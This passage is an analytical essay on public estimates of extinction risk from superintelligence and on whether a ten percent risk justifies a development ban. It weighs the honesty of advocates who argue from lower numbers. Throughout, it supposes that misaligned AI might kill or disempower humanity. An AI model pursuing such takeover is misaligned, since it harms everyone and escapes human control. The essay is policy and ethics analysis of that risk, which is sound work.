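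Around the time the book came out, Max Raskin suggested in *Interview with Nate Soares* that Soares was not claiming 100 percent. Soares agreed, saying that there was plenty of hope and that the book was not called *We All Die*. World leaders could decide not to build superintelligence, he said, so meeting the condition in the first half of the title was mostly a choice. A little later he said, "I expect to die from this", and called it his top guess. The two remarks are consistent because he hoped nobody would build it but did not think that was the most likely outcome. Quoting them without his point about the title could make him sound as if he had changed his mind within minutes.

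He drew the same distinction for Yascha Mounk in *Nate Soares on Why AI Could Kill Us All*, late in 2025. He said that everyone dying was "the most likely outcome" if anyone built superintelligence, but that humanity could still shut the work down, and he was not calling the disaster inevitable. Read literally, "most likely" is far weaker than 95 percent and could mean 51. Yudkowsky had used almost the same phrase in TIME while insisting that he meant something close to certain, so it seems to be a habit of speech rather than a retreat to a weaker claim. It can still mislead a listener who has not heard the stronger statements.

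Soares made an overall claim to the New Zealand broadcaster RNZ, whose *Could AI end up killing us?* (2025) reports him as saying it was a good bet that someone born today was more likely to die from something AI does than to finish high school. A year later, a podcast host asked him whether he thought there was more than a 50 percent chance that humans would not be around in ten years. Gioino reports that he said yes and again denied that it was inevitable.

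These estimates are consistent. If extinction is about 95 percent likely on the current path, an overall risk above 50 percent within ten years means that Soares must think the world will more likely than not stay on that path and reach superintelligence in that time. One can dispute both estimates, but he has stated them publicly.

In his September 2026 article, Soares described as mainstream a ten percent chance of extinction "if we rush to build superintelligence". Hubinger's figure has no such condition, but applying the condition to it does not overstate his position. If the danger comes from building superintelligence, the risk given that someone builds it must be at least as high as the overall risk, so anyone who accepts ten percent overall also accepts at least ten percent on Soares's condition.

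Other advocates with high estimates are just as open. Connor Leahy, who co-founded the research group EleutherAI, appears in public lists of p(doom) estimates at 90 percent or more. He has written with Gabriel Alfour against concealing one's views on AI risk, and in November 2025 he and Soares argued for a global halt to the AI race on the podcast episode *The AI Doomers* (2025). According to Axios, the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy has put the chances at 99.99 percent.

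In the table below, a dash means that the quoted statement contains no ten percent figure.

| Speaker | Own estimate | Conditional on | Date | Public use of ten percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Everyone dying is the most likely result | Building superhuman AI in current circumstances | March 2023 | — |
| Yudkowsky | "I expect that we all die" | Nothing | March 2023 | — |
| MIRI | It will kill everyone | Building misaligned smarter-than-human AI | 2024 | Quotes Hinton's figure in *The Problem* (2025) |
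| Soares | At least 95% | Current trends continuing | August 2025 | — |
| Soares | Worse than the 10 and 25% he quoted | Not stated | December 2025 | Quotes Hinton's figure on KERA |
| Soares | Everyone dying is the most likely outcome | Building smarter-than-human AI with current techniques | September 2026 | Calls "at least a 10% chance" mainstream |
| Soares | More than 50% within ten years | Nothing | October 2026 | — |
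| Leahy | 90% or more | Not stated | Undated | — |
| Yampolskiy | 99.99% | Not stated | Reported September 2026 | — |

Both times Soares himself used the ten percent figure, he also said his own estimate was higher. His phrase "worse than that" is vague, but he had given The Times a number four months earlier.

A critic can't infer someone's estimate from the people they associate with. In *Living with a 50% P(AI Doom)*, Liron Shapira describes discussing the outlook of a "Yudkowskian" and gives his own estimate as 50 percent. He hosts debates on AI doom, and most outsiders would place him in the same camp as Yudkowsky, but his estimate is well short of Yudkowsky's near-certainty.

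Speakers might also publicly give estimates higher than the ones they believe. The forum commenter who deferred at a discount pointed out that if listeners routinely mark down what worried specialists say, the specialists have a reason to say something more extreme. Someone replying in the same discussion agreed that the incentive existed but doubted that anyone was acting on it. What people do with their own money is some evidence of what they believe. Soares told the podcast host that he has not paid into his 401(k), an American retirement account, for a decade, which will cost him money if he is wrong. That makes it hard to believe that he thinks the risk is small, though it doesn't show whether he privately puts it at 60 percent or 95.

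### Claims about what others believe in private

If anyone in this debate hides a high estimate, it is more likely to be someone with a moderate reputation. MIRI wrote in its strategy that many other organisations were taking a pragmatic, coalition-building approach, and that many of their staff agreed with MIRI in private, "but in public, they say the watered-down version of the message." MIRI gave this as one of its reasons for speaking bluntly. If MIRI is right, the charge of understatement applies to staff at the more diplomatic organisations, not to MIRI.

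MIRI named no one, however, and did not say how many people it meant or what they had agreed with. They might share its probability of extinction, or only its wish for a shutdown, which someone who puts the risk at 20 percent could easily support. MIRI's impression may also be skewed, because people talking to its staff may play up their agreement to be friendly, and those who think MIRI is badly wrong may not seek the conversation. MIRI made the remark while arguing that the field lacked a candid voice, which it proposed to supply.

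Yudkowsky had said something similar in TIME a year earlier. He wrote that many researchers working on AI systems thought the world was heading for catastrophe, "with more of them daring to say it in private than in public", but believed that others would carry on even if they quit. He named nobody either. Because he founded MIRI, the two statements may come from the same conversations, so his does little to confirm the other.

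The alignment researcher whom AI Impacts interviewed is at least a specific case. This employee of a major AI lab anonymously put the probability of permanent human disempowerment at 85 percent. Anonymity may have made the researcher frank, but it also prevents anyone from checking whether they say the same thing under their own name. The researcher put the probability of extinction, the outcome that MIRI campaigns about, at 25 percent, so it would be a stretch to say that they agree with MIRI.

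When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he said that people inside the labs could see the hazards clearly but carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a reply from Hubinger, another lab employee, who said that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" Hubinger added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one.

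This supports part of what MIRI and Yudkowsky had alleged, since the public clearly had not known how worried some of these employees were. It is much weaker evidence that the employees were privately almost certain of catastrophe. Hubinger says "we" only about the belief that AI could kill everyone, and he gives "more than ten percent" only as a lower bound on his own estimate. The general view was not a secret either. Axios pointed out that some of the most influential people in AI had been giving similar numbers for years, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25 percent.

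Outsiders also disagreed about Hubinger's remark. According to Axios, some people treated it as a disastrous slip by an employee, and others as fear marketing ahead of a stock market flotation that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. The first group assumed that he had revealed a real belief and the second that he had exaggerated one for money, but the remark alone could not show which group was right.

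Leaked messages or sworn testimony could show that a person's private estimate is higher than their public one, provided both concern the same outcome under the same conditions. An anonymous survey might show that a profession is more worried than its public statements suggest, but it would not identify the members whose public statements differed from their beliefs.

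## Testing whether a ten percent risk supports the policy demanded

Someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 95 percent and someone who puts it at ten percent can support the same policy without settling whose estimate is better, if the policy is right at both probabilities. People who use the ten percent argument are in effect claiming that their conclusion is robust, meaning that it holds across the whole range of probabilities in dispute.

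That would be valuable, because the dispute over the number may never end. The superforecasters' median of 0.38 percent came from a 2022 tournament in which forecasters and AI experts spent months trying to persuade each other. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) reports that few of them changed their minds, even though the organisers paid for successful persuasion. If a government waited for agreement, someone could build superintelligence first.

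### The plane without landing gear

On the podcast The Great Simplification (2025), Soares asked the host, Nate Hagens, to imagine a plane with no landing gear. Some engineers warn that anyone who flies in it will crash and die. The engineers who built it admit the gear is missing, but plan to build it during the flight and give themselves an 80 percent chance of success. Soares then supposed that the optimists disagreed over whether the chance was 98 or 75 percent, and said nobody would want to get on. Those odds mean a 2 or 25 percent chance of a crash, the figures he had just attributed to Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

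The comparison is older than Soares's book. In *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill*, Harari, Harris and Raskin (2023) asked readers of The New York Times whether they would board a plane if half the engineers who built it said it had a ten percent chance of crashing.

Both versions make a fair point. A passenger doesn't have to work out which engineers are right, because even a 2 percent risk is far too high for a flight. But whether a risk is too high depends on the alternatives, and the flight is an obvious case only because the passenger gives up so little by staying on the ground. A patient who will die within a month without an operation might accept one that kills one patient in ten.

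Hagens objected that we are already on the plane and had no say. Soares agreed, and added that the engineers were loading our families too. The lack of consent makes the engineers' conduct worse, but passengers already in the air also face a different decision. They can no longer refuse to board, so they have to choose between ways of coming down. They can't judge whether an emergency landing is safer from only the odds of a crash if the flight continues.

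Soares told Bateman that he would refuse a gamble with a 25 percent chance of killing everyone even if the other 75 percent led to utopia. He said the right response was to find a way to lower the odds. Most people who accept the figure would agree with him, but safety research and regulation are also ways to lower the odds, so refusing the gamble does not by itself favour a ban.

### Chappell's minimal argument

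The philosopher Richard Chappell makes do with a much lower probability, and asks for much less. Chappell (2026), in *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, argues roughly as follows:

1. Humanity will develop superintelligence sooner or later, and a reasonable person should allow at least a 1 percent chance that this happens within five years.
2. The stakes are so high that we can't be confident humanity would long survive it.
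3. Even if AI improves without sudden jumps, humanity could credibly lose power gradually.
4. We should not neglect credible near-term risks of disempowerment or extinction. They call for urgent investigation and investment in precautions.

Chappell concludes that AI risk calls for both. He counts a risk as credible if there is even a 1 percent chance that, within a decade, we develop a technology we can't be confident of surviving. The 1 percent is the chance of building the technology, so his conclusion would still follow if the risk of extinction were lower. For example, someone might give superintelligence a 1 percent chance of arriving within the decade and a one in five chance of killing everyone if it did, which would put the risk of extinction at 0.2 percent.

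Chappell's conclusion is modest. In a footnote, he leaves open what form the precautions should take, because he is addressing people who don't think AI safety is worth discussing at all. An advocate who wants a ban can use his argument to show that AI safety is worth discussing, but needs another argument for the ban itself.

A commenter called fergusq rejected even the modest conclusion. Fergusq thought that the chance of superintelligence in the near future was well below 1 percent, and that the conclusion would fail even at 1 percent. Fergusq argued that researchers can't usefully study the safety of a technology that doesn't exist, and that the only effective law would be a blanket ban on AI research, which would do more harm than good. Chappell replied that he didn't know enough about safety research to comment on that point. Fergusq may well be wrong about the research, but a high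 risk is indeed no reason to adopt a policy that doesn't reduce it.

### Comparing a ban with regulation

Suppose a government has to choose between regulating AI companies and banning the development of superintelligence. The ban costs more, because it gives up more of the benefits and is harder to enforce. If we measure costs as a share of what a catastrophe would destroy, the ban is the better policy when

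(risk under regulation) − (risk under the ban) > (extra cost of the ban).

A ban that removes two more percentage points of risk than regulation justifies extra losses of up to 2 percent of what a catastrophe would destroy. If we count only the roughly eight billion people now alive, that is equivalent to 160 million lives. So someone who starts from ten percent can consistently support very large sacrifices.

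The starting risk doesn't appear in the rule, so it matters only by limiting how much risk a policy can remove. The invented figures below illustrate how two people can apply the same rule and disagree about a ban.

| | Starting from 10% | Starting from 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Risk under regulation | 5% | 90% |
| Risk under a ban | 3% | 40% |
| Extra risk the ban removes | 2 points | 50 points |
| Is a ban worth an extra cost of 1%? | Yes | Yes |
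| Is a ban worth an extra cost of 10%? | No | Yes |

If the ban's extra cost is 1 percent, both people should support it, and they don't need to agree on the probability. If the extra cost is 10 percent, only the person who starts from a 95 percent risk should support it. The person who starts from a ten percent risk may find that risk intolerable and still be right to prefer regulation.

Regulation removes five percentage points of risk in both columns, but that is half of the risk on the left and only about a twentieth on the right. The shares differ because people's estimates come with beliefs about why AI is dangerous. Someone who puts the risk at ten percent probably thinks competent, careful developers can make superintelligence safe, in which case rules that force everyone to be careful will remove much of the risk. Soares thinks nobody knows how to make it safe. He told Clearer Thinking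 that he did not expect it to help if labs committed to sharing data or being transparent, or if a single joint project had no competitors and could take its time. The joint project "still kills us", he said, because people solve hard problems by trial and error, and with superintelligence they don't get a second try.

An advocate who argues from a listener's ten percent estimate should therefore also argue from the beliefs that go with it. Advocates can easily forget this and combine the listener's estimate with their own conviction that nothing short of a ban will help. The resulting argument may rest on a combination of beliefs that neither person holds.

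Two people who agree about how well the policies work can still prefer different ones because they estimate the risk differently. Suppose both expect regulation to remove half of the risk and a ban to remove 70 percent. The ban then removes an extra fifth of the starting risk, which is 2 percentage points if that risk is 10 percent and 19 points if it is 95 percent. If the ban's additional harms are as bad as a 10-point increase in risk, the ban is better than regulation only when the starting risk is above 50 percent. If they are as bad as a 1-point increase, the threshold falls to 5 percent.

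Other assumptions would strengthen the case for a ban. If regulation cut the risk only from 10 percent to 9.5, while a ban still cut it to 3, the ban would be worth an extra loss of up to 6.5 percent. But someone who starts from a ten percent risk can't justify an extra loss of 10 percent unless regulation would increase the risk, because even a perfect ban can't remove more than the original 10 percent.

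A ban could also drive AI development into secret laboratories that took fewer precautions. The risk might then be higher than under regulation, in which case the ban would be a bad idea even if it had no other drawbacks.

The rule is slightly biased against bans, because it counts everything a ban gives up even if the catastrophe happens anyway. Much of that loss would be benefits people never receive, such as new medicines, and the victims of a catastrophe would not have received them either. If we count the loss only where humanity survives, the largest loss that would justify the ban barely changes in the left-hand column, from 2 percent to about 2.1, but rises from 50 percent to about 83 in the right-hand column. In the right-hand column, humanity has a 10 percent chance of survival under regulation and a 60 percent chance under the ban, so the ban would break even if the future it saved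 were only a sixth as good. The gap between the columns widens because people who expect to die anyway have little to lose by giving up the benefits of AI.

### Which demands hold at ten percent

Soares's best answer to all this is that the ban he wants would require little sacrifice. He told Clearer Thinking that most consumers would hardly notice it. In a discussion with Bateman about a freeze, Soares said people could keep ChatGPT, self-driving cars and narrow AI tools for medicine. Inspectors would monitor the specialised chips and the data centres that train new models, which are hard to hide because each draws as much electricity as a small city. Countries that had fallen behind could still catch up to the level the leaders had already reached. He also thinks delay will make a ban harder to enforce, because developers will learn to train dangerous systems in smaller data centres.

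If he is right about the cost, a ten percent risk could justify a ban. To persuade moderate listeners, an advocate would often do better to argue about the cost of a ban than about the probability of catastrophe.

Besides what consumers would lose compared with today, a ban would delay whatever good a safe superintelligence would have done. About 60 million people die each year. If superintelligence could prevent a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would mean six million more deaths. Cutting the risk by two percentage points would save an expected 160 million lives, which would justify about 27 years of delay. If superintelligence could prevent all of those deaths, the same cut would justify less than three years. For someone who thinks the ban cuts the risk by 50 points, the corresponding figures are about 670 years and 67. Counting lives this way is crude, since many of the people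 who die each year are old, but it shows how much the case for a long ban depends on the high estimate.

Soares himself says a global stop "can't last forever". He hopes scientists will use the time to enhance human intelligence, and that smarter people will work out how to build superintelligence safely. Any estimate of the risk under a ban therefore has to include the danger that remains when the ban ends. If nobody has made progress by then, the ban will have given everyone some extra years of life but done little to prevent the catastrophe.

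Enforcing the policy carries risks too, because it could require force. Soares told Bateman that force would be the last resort. Countries would first see that building superintelligence was against their own interests, and a treaty would provide for monitoring. If a country defected, others could sabotage its project without violence, as the Stuxnet computer virus reportedly did to Iran's nuclear programme. When Bateman asked about a defector with nuclear weapons, Soares said that governments should make clear in advance that they feared superintelligence at least as much as nuclear destruction, since a nuclear war would probably leave survivors.

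That position is reasonable on his own estimate, but much harder to defend from ten percent. Suppose being willing to use force creates a 5 percent chance of a nuclear war that kills half of humanity. The expected loss is 2.5 percent of everyone alive, which is more than the two points of risk that the ban removes in the left-hand column. In the right-hand column, that loss offsets only 2.5 of the 50 points the ban removes.

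A ten percent risk therefore easily supports research and precautions of the kind Chappell has in mind. The same is probably true of monitoring the largest data centres and building the off-switch that MIRI has asked for, because these impose little burden and keep a later shutdown possible. A ten percent risk may also support a short pause. But a ban lasting several decades needs the high estimate unless its benefits turn out to be large and its harms small. The same goes for being ready to fight a nuclear power over a data centre, and for the view that anything short of a ban is futile.

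The charge of overreach is strongest when a campaigner persuades an audience that a ten percent risk is too high, then counts everyone who agreed as a supporter of an indefinite ban backed by airstrikes. The audience agreed that the risk called for some action, but the campaigner has not shown that it justifies that policy.

Soares came close to making this mistake when he told Clearer Thinking that the heads of AI companies should admit the world would be better off if all their companies had to shut down. He said this followed from their belief that AI has at least a 25 percent chance of killing everyone. This conclusion follows if a chief executive also thinks that a shutdown would be workable and have fairly small downsides, and that milder measures would achieve little. An executive who expected good regulation to cut the risk from 25 percent to 5 could consistently disagree, but would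 still have to explain why the company was racing ahead before the regulation existed.

### A reviewer at 2.6 percent

A blogger who reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* shows how someone can take the danger very seriously and still reject a ban. The reviewer puts the chance that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone at 2.6 percent, after estimating five ways in which we might escape:

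- There is a 10 percent chance that nobody builds superintelligent agents.
- If somebody does, there is a 70 percent chance that ordinary training makes them safe enough.
- If it doesn't, there is a 70 percent chance that researchers solve the problem with better methods.
- If they fail, there is a 60 percent chance that a near miss leads people to shut the technology down.
- If nobody shuts it down, there is a 20 percent chance that the AI proves unable to kill or disempower everyone.

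Disaster requires all five to fail, so the probability is

0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 ≈ 0.026.

The reviewer compares our situation to riding in a car with a ten-year-old at the wheel, says the world should be doing a lot more to prevent an AI catastrophe, and urges readers to work on alignment. But the reviewer rejects the book's strategy, calling it "ban or bust," and prefers the approach of the philosopher William MacAskill, who puts the risk of an AI takeover between 1 and 40 percent and wants to try many measures that each help a little, including ways to slow AI development.

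This combination makes sense under the rule. A ban can remove at most 2.6 points of the risk from misaligned AI. The reviewer also expects people to impose something like a ban if they see a near miss. Without that expectation the risk would be about 6.5 percent, so the expected future shutdown already removes some of the risk that a ban would remove today. Better alignment methods matter even more, because the risk would be about 8.6 percent if they had no chance of success. It is therefore natural for the reviewer to put research first.

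The reviewer's 2.6 percent is below ten, but the reviewer separately gives about an 8 percent chance that AI will cause extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways. If the two risks don't overlap, they add up to a little over ten percent. The reviewer therefore more or less accepts the premise of the ten percent argument without accepting the ban. Other dangers also complicate the choice. MacAskill worries about a small group seizing power, and wants measures against AI takeover to avoid making that more likely. A ban that gave a few governments control over the world's advanced chips might increase that risk.

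Soares could dispute the reviewer's estimates, starting with the 70 percent chance that ordinary training is enough. He might be right, but he would then be arguing for a higher probability, which the ten percent argument was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Pascal's mugging

Some critics say that arguments from a small chance of an enormous disaster are a form of Pascal's mugging. In this thought experiment, which Yudkowsky named in 2007, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to kill an astronomical number of people if you refuse. Even if you don't believe the stranger, multiplying the tiny probability that the threat is real by the number of supposed victims can seem to justify handing over the money. If it doesn't, the stranger can name a larger number. The name refers to Blaise Pascal's argument that believing in God is rational because even a minute chance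 of eternity in hell outweighs whatever belief requires you to give up.

Ten percent is too large a probability for this objection to apply. Sensible people routinely take precautions against much smaller risks, and the calculations above involve at most eight billion lives, with no infinities. The objection applies even less to Soares's own view. He told Clearer Thinking that people often mishear him as saying that the risk is tiny but still deserves attention, a misreading that he and Yudkowsky had chosen their title to prevent.

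The objection has more force against one defence of a costly ban. An advocate may say that extinction would destroy every future generation as well as everyone now alive. The loss is then so vast that almost any cost is negligible in comparison, and even a century-long ban passes easily at a ten percent risk. But it also passes at a hundredth of one percent, or at far smaller probabilities, so the ten percent figure no longer makes any difference and the argument begins to look like the stranger's.

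Narayanan and Kapoor think this kind of reasoning strongly influences people who work on AI safety. It isn't foolish to care about future generations, but an advocate whose case for a ban depends on them should say so, because a listener who agrees that nobody should board a plane with a ten percent chance of crashing is probably thinking about the passengers, not their future descendants.

### The objection that the numbers are unreliable

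Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor write that a ten percent risk of AI catastrophe over a few decades would "obviously" make AI a top priority for society. They accept that even a 1 percent chance of losing billions of lives would have drastic implications for policy if governments had good grounds to believe the figure, but they argue that nobody has such grounds.

They argue that a forecaster can try to justify a probability in three ways, and that all three fail here. Insurers estimate the risk of a car accident from records of similar drivers, but no past cases resemble extinction by AI. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they understand the physics and have observed thousands of small impacts, but nobody has a comparable theory of superintelligence. The third way is personal judgement, and people's judgements differ widely. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter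 of the AI experts gave at least 12 percent for extinction by 2100, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures at least a hundred times lower.

Track records can't settle who is right. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, one of whom always knows the true probability. The other is just as good except that she never forecasts below 1 percent, so she greatly exaggerates very rare dangers. Telling them apart with reasonable confidence would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring method and about a trillion under another.

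They consider restrictions on AI development unnecessary and likely to increase the risk, and conclude that governments should reject them. Governments should instead choose policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible.

An advocate can reply that unreliable estimates aren't necessarily too high. Suppose an official thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the optimists are right and the risk is 1 percent, and a 20 percent chance that the pessimists are right and it is 50 percent. The official's overall estimate should be 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 50, or 10.8 percent. An official who thinks the optimists are probably right can therefore still arrive at a figure near ten percent. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that the official made up the 80 and the 20 as well. They also suspect that published estimates are too high, because people who expect AI to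 transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers.

Their deeper reason for resisting restrictions is the political principle that a state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They therefore place the burden of proof on whoever proposes a restriction. One response, suggested by Hagens's remark about the plane, is that the companies are also acting on a controversial belief, namely that they can manage the danger, and the rest of us will be harmed if they are wrong.

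One reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay asked why governments should insist on policies that help if the risk is negligible, but not on policies that help if it is high. The question is a good one because Narayanan and Kapoor also want a conclusion that holds across a range of probabilities, and they have simply extended that range down to almost zero. Precautions with few drawbacks can be justified at both ends of the range, but a ban can be justified at the low end only if it has almost no drawbacks or brings other benefits.

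Another reader raised a problem that is more serious for advocates of a ban. To choose a policy, a government needs to know how much the policy would change the risk, which a p(doom) doesn't measure. In the reader's example, if we were sure that we could deflect any asteroid heading for Earth, we would estimate the risk of an impact at close to zero, but it would be absurd to conclude that nobody needed to deflect one. Similarly, some people who estimate the risk from AI assume that governments will act, while others assume that they won't.

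The ten percent figure comes from surveys in which researchers estimated how likely a catastrophe was, not how far regulation would reduce the danger or how much further a ban would. An advocate who claims that a ban would remove two more percentage points of risk than regulation is therefore relying on a shakier guess than the ten percent itself. This hardly matters for a cheap precaution, but it matters a lot for an expensive ban, because the true difference could easily be zero and someone who starts from ten percent has little room for error. Anyone who wants such a ban will usually have to defend the higher estimate of the risk.

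## Deciding whether arguing from a lower number is honest

Suppose an advocate who puts the risk at 95 percent argues from ten percent for a measure that ten percent would justify, such as monitoring the largest data centres. Her argument may be sound and still give listeners a false idea of what she believes. Philosophers disagree about how much a speaker in that position owes her audience. AI risk campaigners have argued over a similar question, sometimes bitterly, since at least 2023.

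### Arguing from someone else's premises

The political philosopher John Rawls thought people could properly argue from premises they do not hold, which he called "reasoning from conjecture" in *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited* (1997). Speakers start from what they take to be the listener's religious or philosophical doctrine and try to show that the listener can accept a conclusion on that basis. For example, an atheist might suggest to a believer that religious toleration is a limit God has set on human liberty. The atheist offers this as a reason the believer could accept, without asserting it.

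Rawls requires conjecture to be "sincere and not manipulative", so speakers must explain their intentions openly and state that they do not assert the premises. "Even if it were only ten percent, we should stop" comes close to meeting this condition, because the speaker grants the figure without asserting it. Adding "I think it is much higher" would remove any doubt, and Rawls's condition doesn't require her to say how much higher.

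The duty to explain her intentions may be harder to meet. If she asks only for monitoring but privately plans to use the listener's agreement as a first step towards an indefinite ban, she has hidden the purpose of the conversation, even if she has been open about the number.

Rawls also describes declaration, in which people state their own doctrine without expecting others to share it. An advocate who says "I think it is 95 percent, but let's use your ten" is making a declaration and then reasoning from conjecture.

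Some philosophers think conjecture is insincere even with these safeguards. Jonathan Quong objects that if I don't believe your religious doctrine justifies a law, I can't sincerely tell you that it does. Micah Schwartzman has defended Rawls's practice against the charge of insincerity. Even if Quong is right about religion, his objection has little force against the ten percent argument. An atheist who argues from a believer's premise thinks it gives the conclusion no support, whereas an advocate who puts the risk at 95 percent thinks the listener's estimate is too low and the case for acting is therefore stronger than the listener supposes.

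### Believing that ten percent is enough

In *Judicial Sincerity*, Schwartzman (2008) imagines three appeal judges who agree on the outcome of a case. One believes that either of two reasons would justify the outcome on its own, and prefers the first because it would extend the law in a direction he likes. His colleagues think the first reason is legally wrong. To keep the court unanimous, he writes an opinion that gives only the second.

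Schwartzman thinks this judge has done his duty, because the judge believes the reason he published and believes it is sufficient. Schwartzman says people use "candour" in two senses. In the narrower sense, a candid judge gives enough information to avoid knowingly misleading anyone about the decision. In the broader sense, he discloses everything he considers relevant. Schwartzman requires the first and thinks the second goes beyond a judge's duty.

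An advocate is in the judge's position if she believes that a 95 percent risk would justify her demand and that a ten percent risk would too. She may then argue from ten percent alone, provided she doesn't mislead anyone about her own estimate. But Schwartzman also says that judges may assert only reasons they themselves believe sufficient, and an advocate can easily forget to check whether hers meet this standard. One way to check is to ask whether she would still want the same policy if new evidence convinced her that the risk was exactly ten percent. If she would then settle for strict regulation, she doesn't believe that "even ten percent justifies a ban", and saying so would be insincere even if she announced that her own estimate is 95 percent.

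A footnote in Schwartzman's essay gives a good parallel for the lower-bound statement. Persecutors looking for St Athanasius met him on a river, rowing the other way, and asked where the traitor Athanasius was. "Not far away," he replied, and rowed past them. He said nothing he believed to be false, so he was sincere by Schwartzman's definition, but he was not candid in either sense. A speaker who puts the risk at 95 percent and tells strangers it is "at least ten percent" does much the same thing, without the excuse of being in danger from the listeners.

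Schwartzman's argument depends on judges' power to make people obey. Campaigners have no such power, so their duties may be lighter. But someone who calls for a global halt is asking governments to use force, and the people who would have to obey can reasonably ask whether she believes her own argument.

### Whether misleading is better than lying

In *Just go ahead and lie*, the philosopher Jennifer Saul (2012) argues that, other things being equal, deliberately misleading someone is no better than lying to them. Many people would disagree and say that Athanasius at least did better than if he had lied. As Webber (2023) summarises Saul's reasons, lying and misleading need not differ in intention or outcome, and they hardly differ in method, since liars and misleaders both use the ordinary rules of conversation to create a false belief.

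In one of Saul's cases, a dying woman asks her doctor whether her son is well. The doctor saw him yesterday, when he was fine, but knows that he has since been killed. The doctor could lie by saying "He's fine" or truthfully say "I saw him yesterday and he was fine", but either answer would leave the woman with the same false belief.

If Saul is right, an advocate who wants a committee to think her estimate is low acts no better morally by saying "it is at least ten percent", which is true, than by saying "I think it is ten percent", which is a lie. Saul's argument compares lying with deliberate misleading, so it doesn't apply to an advocate who said "at least" carelessly.

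Other philosophers rank lying and misleading differently. Rees (2014), in *Better Lie*, thinks misleading is generally worse, because a liar abuses listeners' trust in what she asserts, while a misleader also abuses the trust they show in working out what she means beyond it. Webber (2013), in *Liar!*, takes the more traditional view that lying deserves stronger condemnation, because the two damage a speaker's credibility in different ways. But Webber condemns misleading too, so none of the three would accept the literal truth of "at least ten percent" as a complete defence.

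Saul allows exceptions. According to Times Higher Education's review of her book *Lying, Misleading, & What is Said*, misleading may be preferable to lying in the witness box. A plausible reason is that courtrooms have lawyers whose job is to ask follow-up questions. Legislators at a hearing may not know enough about AI to notice that "at least ten percent" leaves a question open, so an expert witness there has a weaker excuse for misleading them.

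### The charge of lying among advocates

Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour made a harsher version of Saul's claim in a 2023 essay. They wrote that many people they had met in AI safety wanted all progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI) to stop, but thought a stop was infeasible. According to the essay, these people therefore supported milder measures in public and kept quiet about wanting a stop, for fear of losing influence. The essay's latest example was support for responsible scaling policies, in which AI companies set safety conditions for continuing to build more powerful models.

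Leahy and Alfour called this lying. In their view, anyone who hides their beliefs in a way that predictably leads others to believe something false is lying, whatever their intentions. Saul, by contrast, distinguishes lying from misleading, but says that deliberately misleading someone is as bad as lying to them.

Daniel, a commenter whose reply was by far the most upvoted, thought the essay stretched the word "lie" to put opponents on the defensive. He wrote that most people would call the behaviour misleading, or at most a lie by omission, and that the essay would have been better if it had said so. He also denied that campaigning for a second-best policy is dishonest. Someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can campaign for $15 because it is more likely to pass, as long as they don't misrepresent their preference elsewhere.

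Daniel was right on both points, but the second justifies only some uses of the ten percent argument. The wage campaigner believes what she tells voters, that $15 would be an improvement. A speaker who puts the risk at 95 percent can likewise believe that "ten percent is enough to justify monitoring". But if that speaker says "I think the risk is ten percent", it is more like the campaigner telling voters that $15 is the wage she considers ideal.

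The essay also states a lower bound on the risk. Leahy and Alfour wanted leading organisations to announce that in a sane world all AGI progress should stop, and that otherwise there is "more than a 10% chance" that we all die. Elsewhere they say almost the same thing themselves. They don't give their own estimates, though public lists put Leahy's at 90 percent or more. If readers predictably concluded from his sentence that he thought the risk was a little over ten percent, the sentence would be a lie by his own definition.

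The wording is easy to defend in a joint announcement. If the signatories' estimates run from 15 to 95 percent, they can honestly sign only a sentence that is true for all of them, and readers understand that a shared statement gives the minimum everyone agrees on. Two authors writing an essay have less need for a minimum. Their readers did learn that both wanted all AGI progress to stop, which suggests a high estimate without stating one.

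Some of the people they wanted to sign may not have believed the announcement either, and an accuser has to show that people hold a belief before accusing them of hiding it. One reader pointed out that many in AI safety expect good regulation to bring the risk below ten percent without a general pause. The condition was also ambiguous, because "if we don't" could mean "if we don't stop today" or "if we never stop". Another reader was happy to say on the record that they would press a magic button to halt AGI progress for 50 years, but didn't think it very important for everyone to say so in public.

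### The sentences Soares approves and rejects

In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares (2025) also wants people to say what they believe, but he calls failing to do so cowardice rather than lying. He uses "courage" to mean plainly naming what they think is the real problem, which he believes they can do politely. He would be satisfied with someone who told a senator their best understanding of the evidence, accepted that the senator might disagree, and offered to work together where their interests overlapped. MIRI, which had already promised to be blunt, also published the essay on its website.

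In the comments, Soares gave three examples of what he meant. He approves of saying that the race towards superintelligence is ridiculously risky and that humanity shouldn't be doing it, and of telling someone that the risk is not tiny and that AI is their most likely cause of death. The third example is a developer who says that nobody should be allowed to race, and that ideally every AI company would shut down, but that they are building superintelligence anyway because they believe they will do it better than the next person. Soares finds the conduct perhaps a bit cowardly, but he thinks saying this is courageous if it is true of the speaker.

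He rejects three other sentences when they come from someone who thinks the danger from superintelligence is substantial or pressing:

- We can all agree that it would be bad if terrorists used AI to make bioweapons.
- Even if you think the chance is very small, it is worth focusing on because the consequences are so huge.
- In some unlikely but extreme cases these companies put civilisation at risk, and they should be responsible for managing those "tail risks".

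The bioweapons sentence is true but leaves out the speaker's main worry. The sentence about tail risks is worse because it calls the cases "unlikely", which a speaker who thinks catastrophe is likely does not believe. The remaining sentence is an "even if" argument that, taken literally, implies nothing about the speaker's own estimate, so it is harder to see why Soares objects to it.

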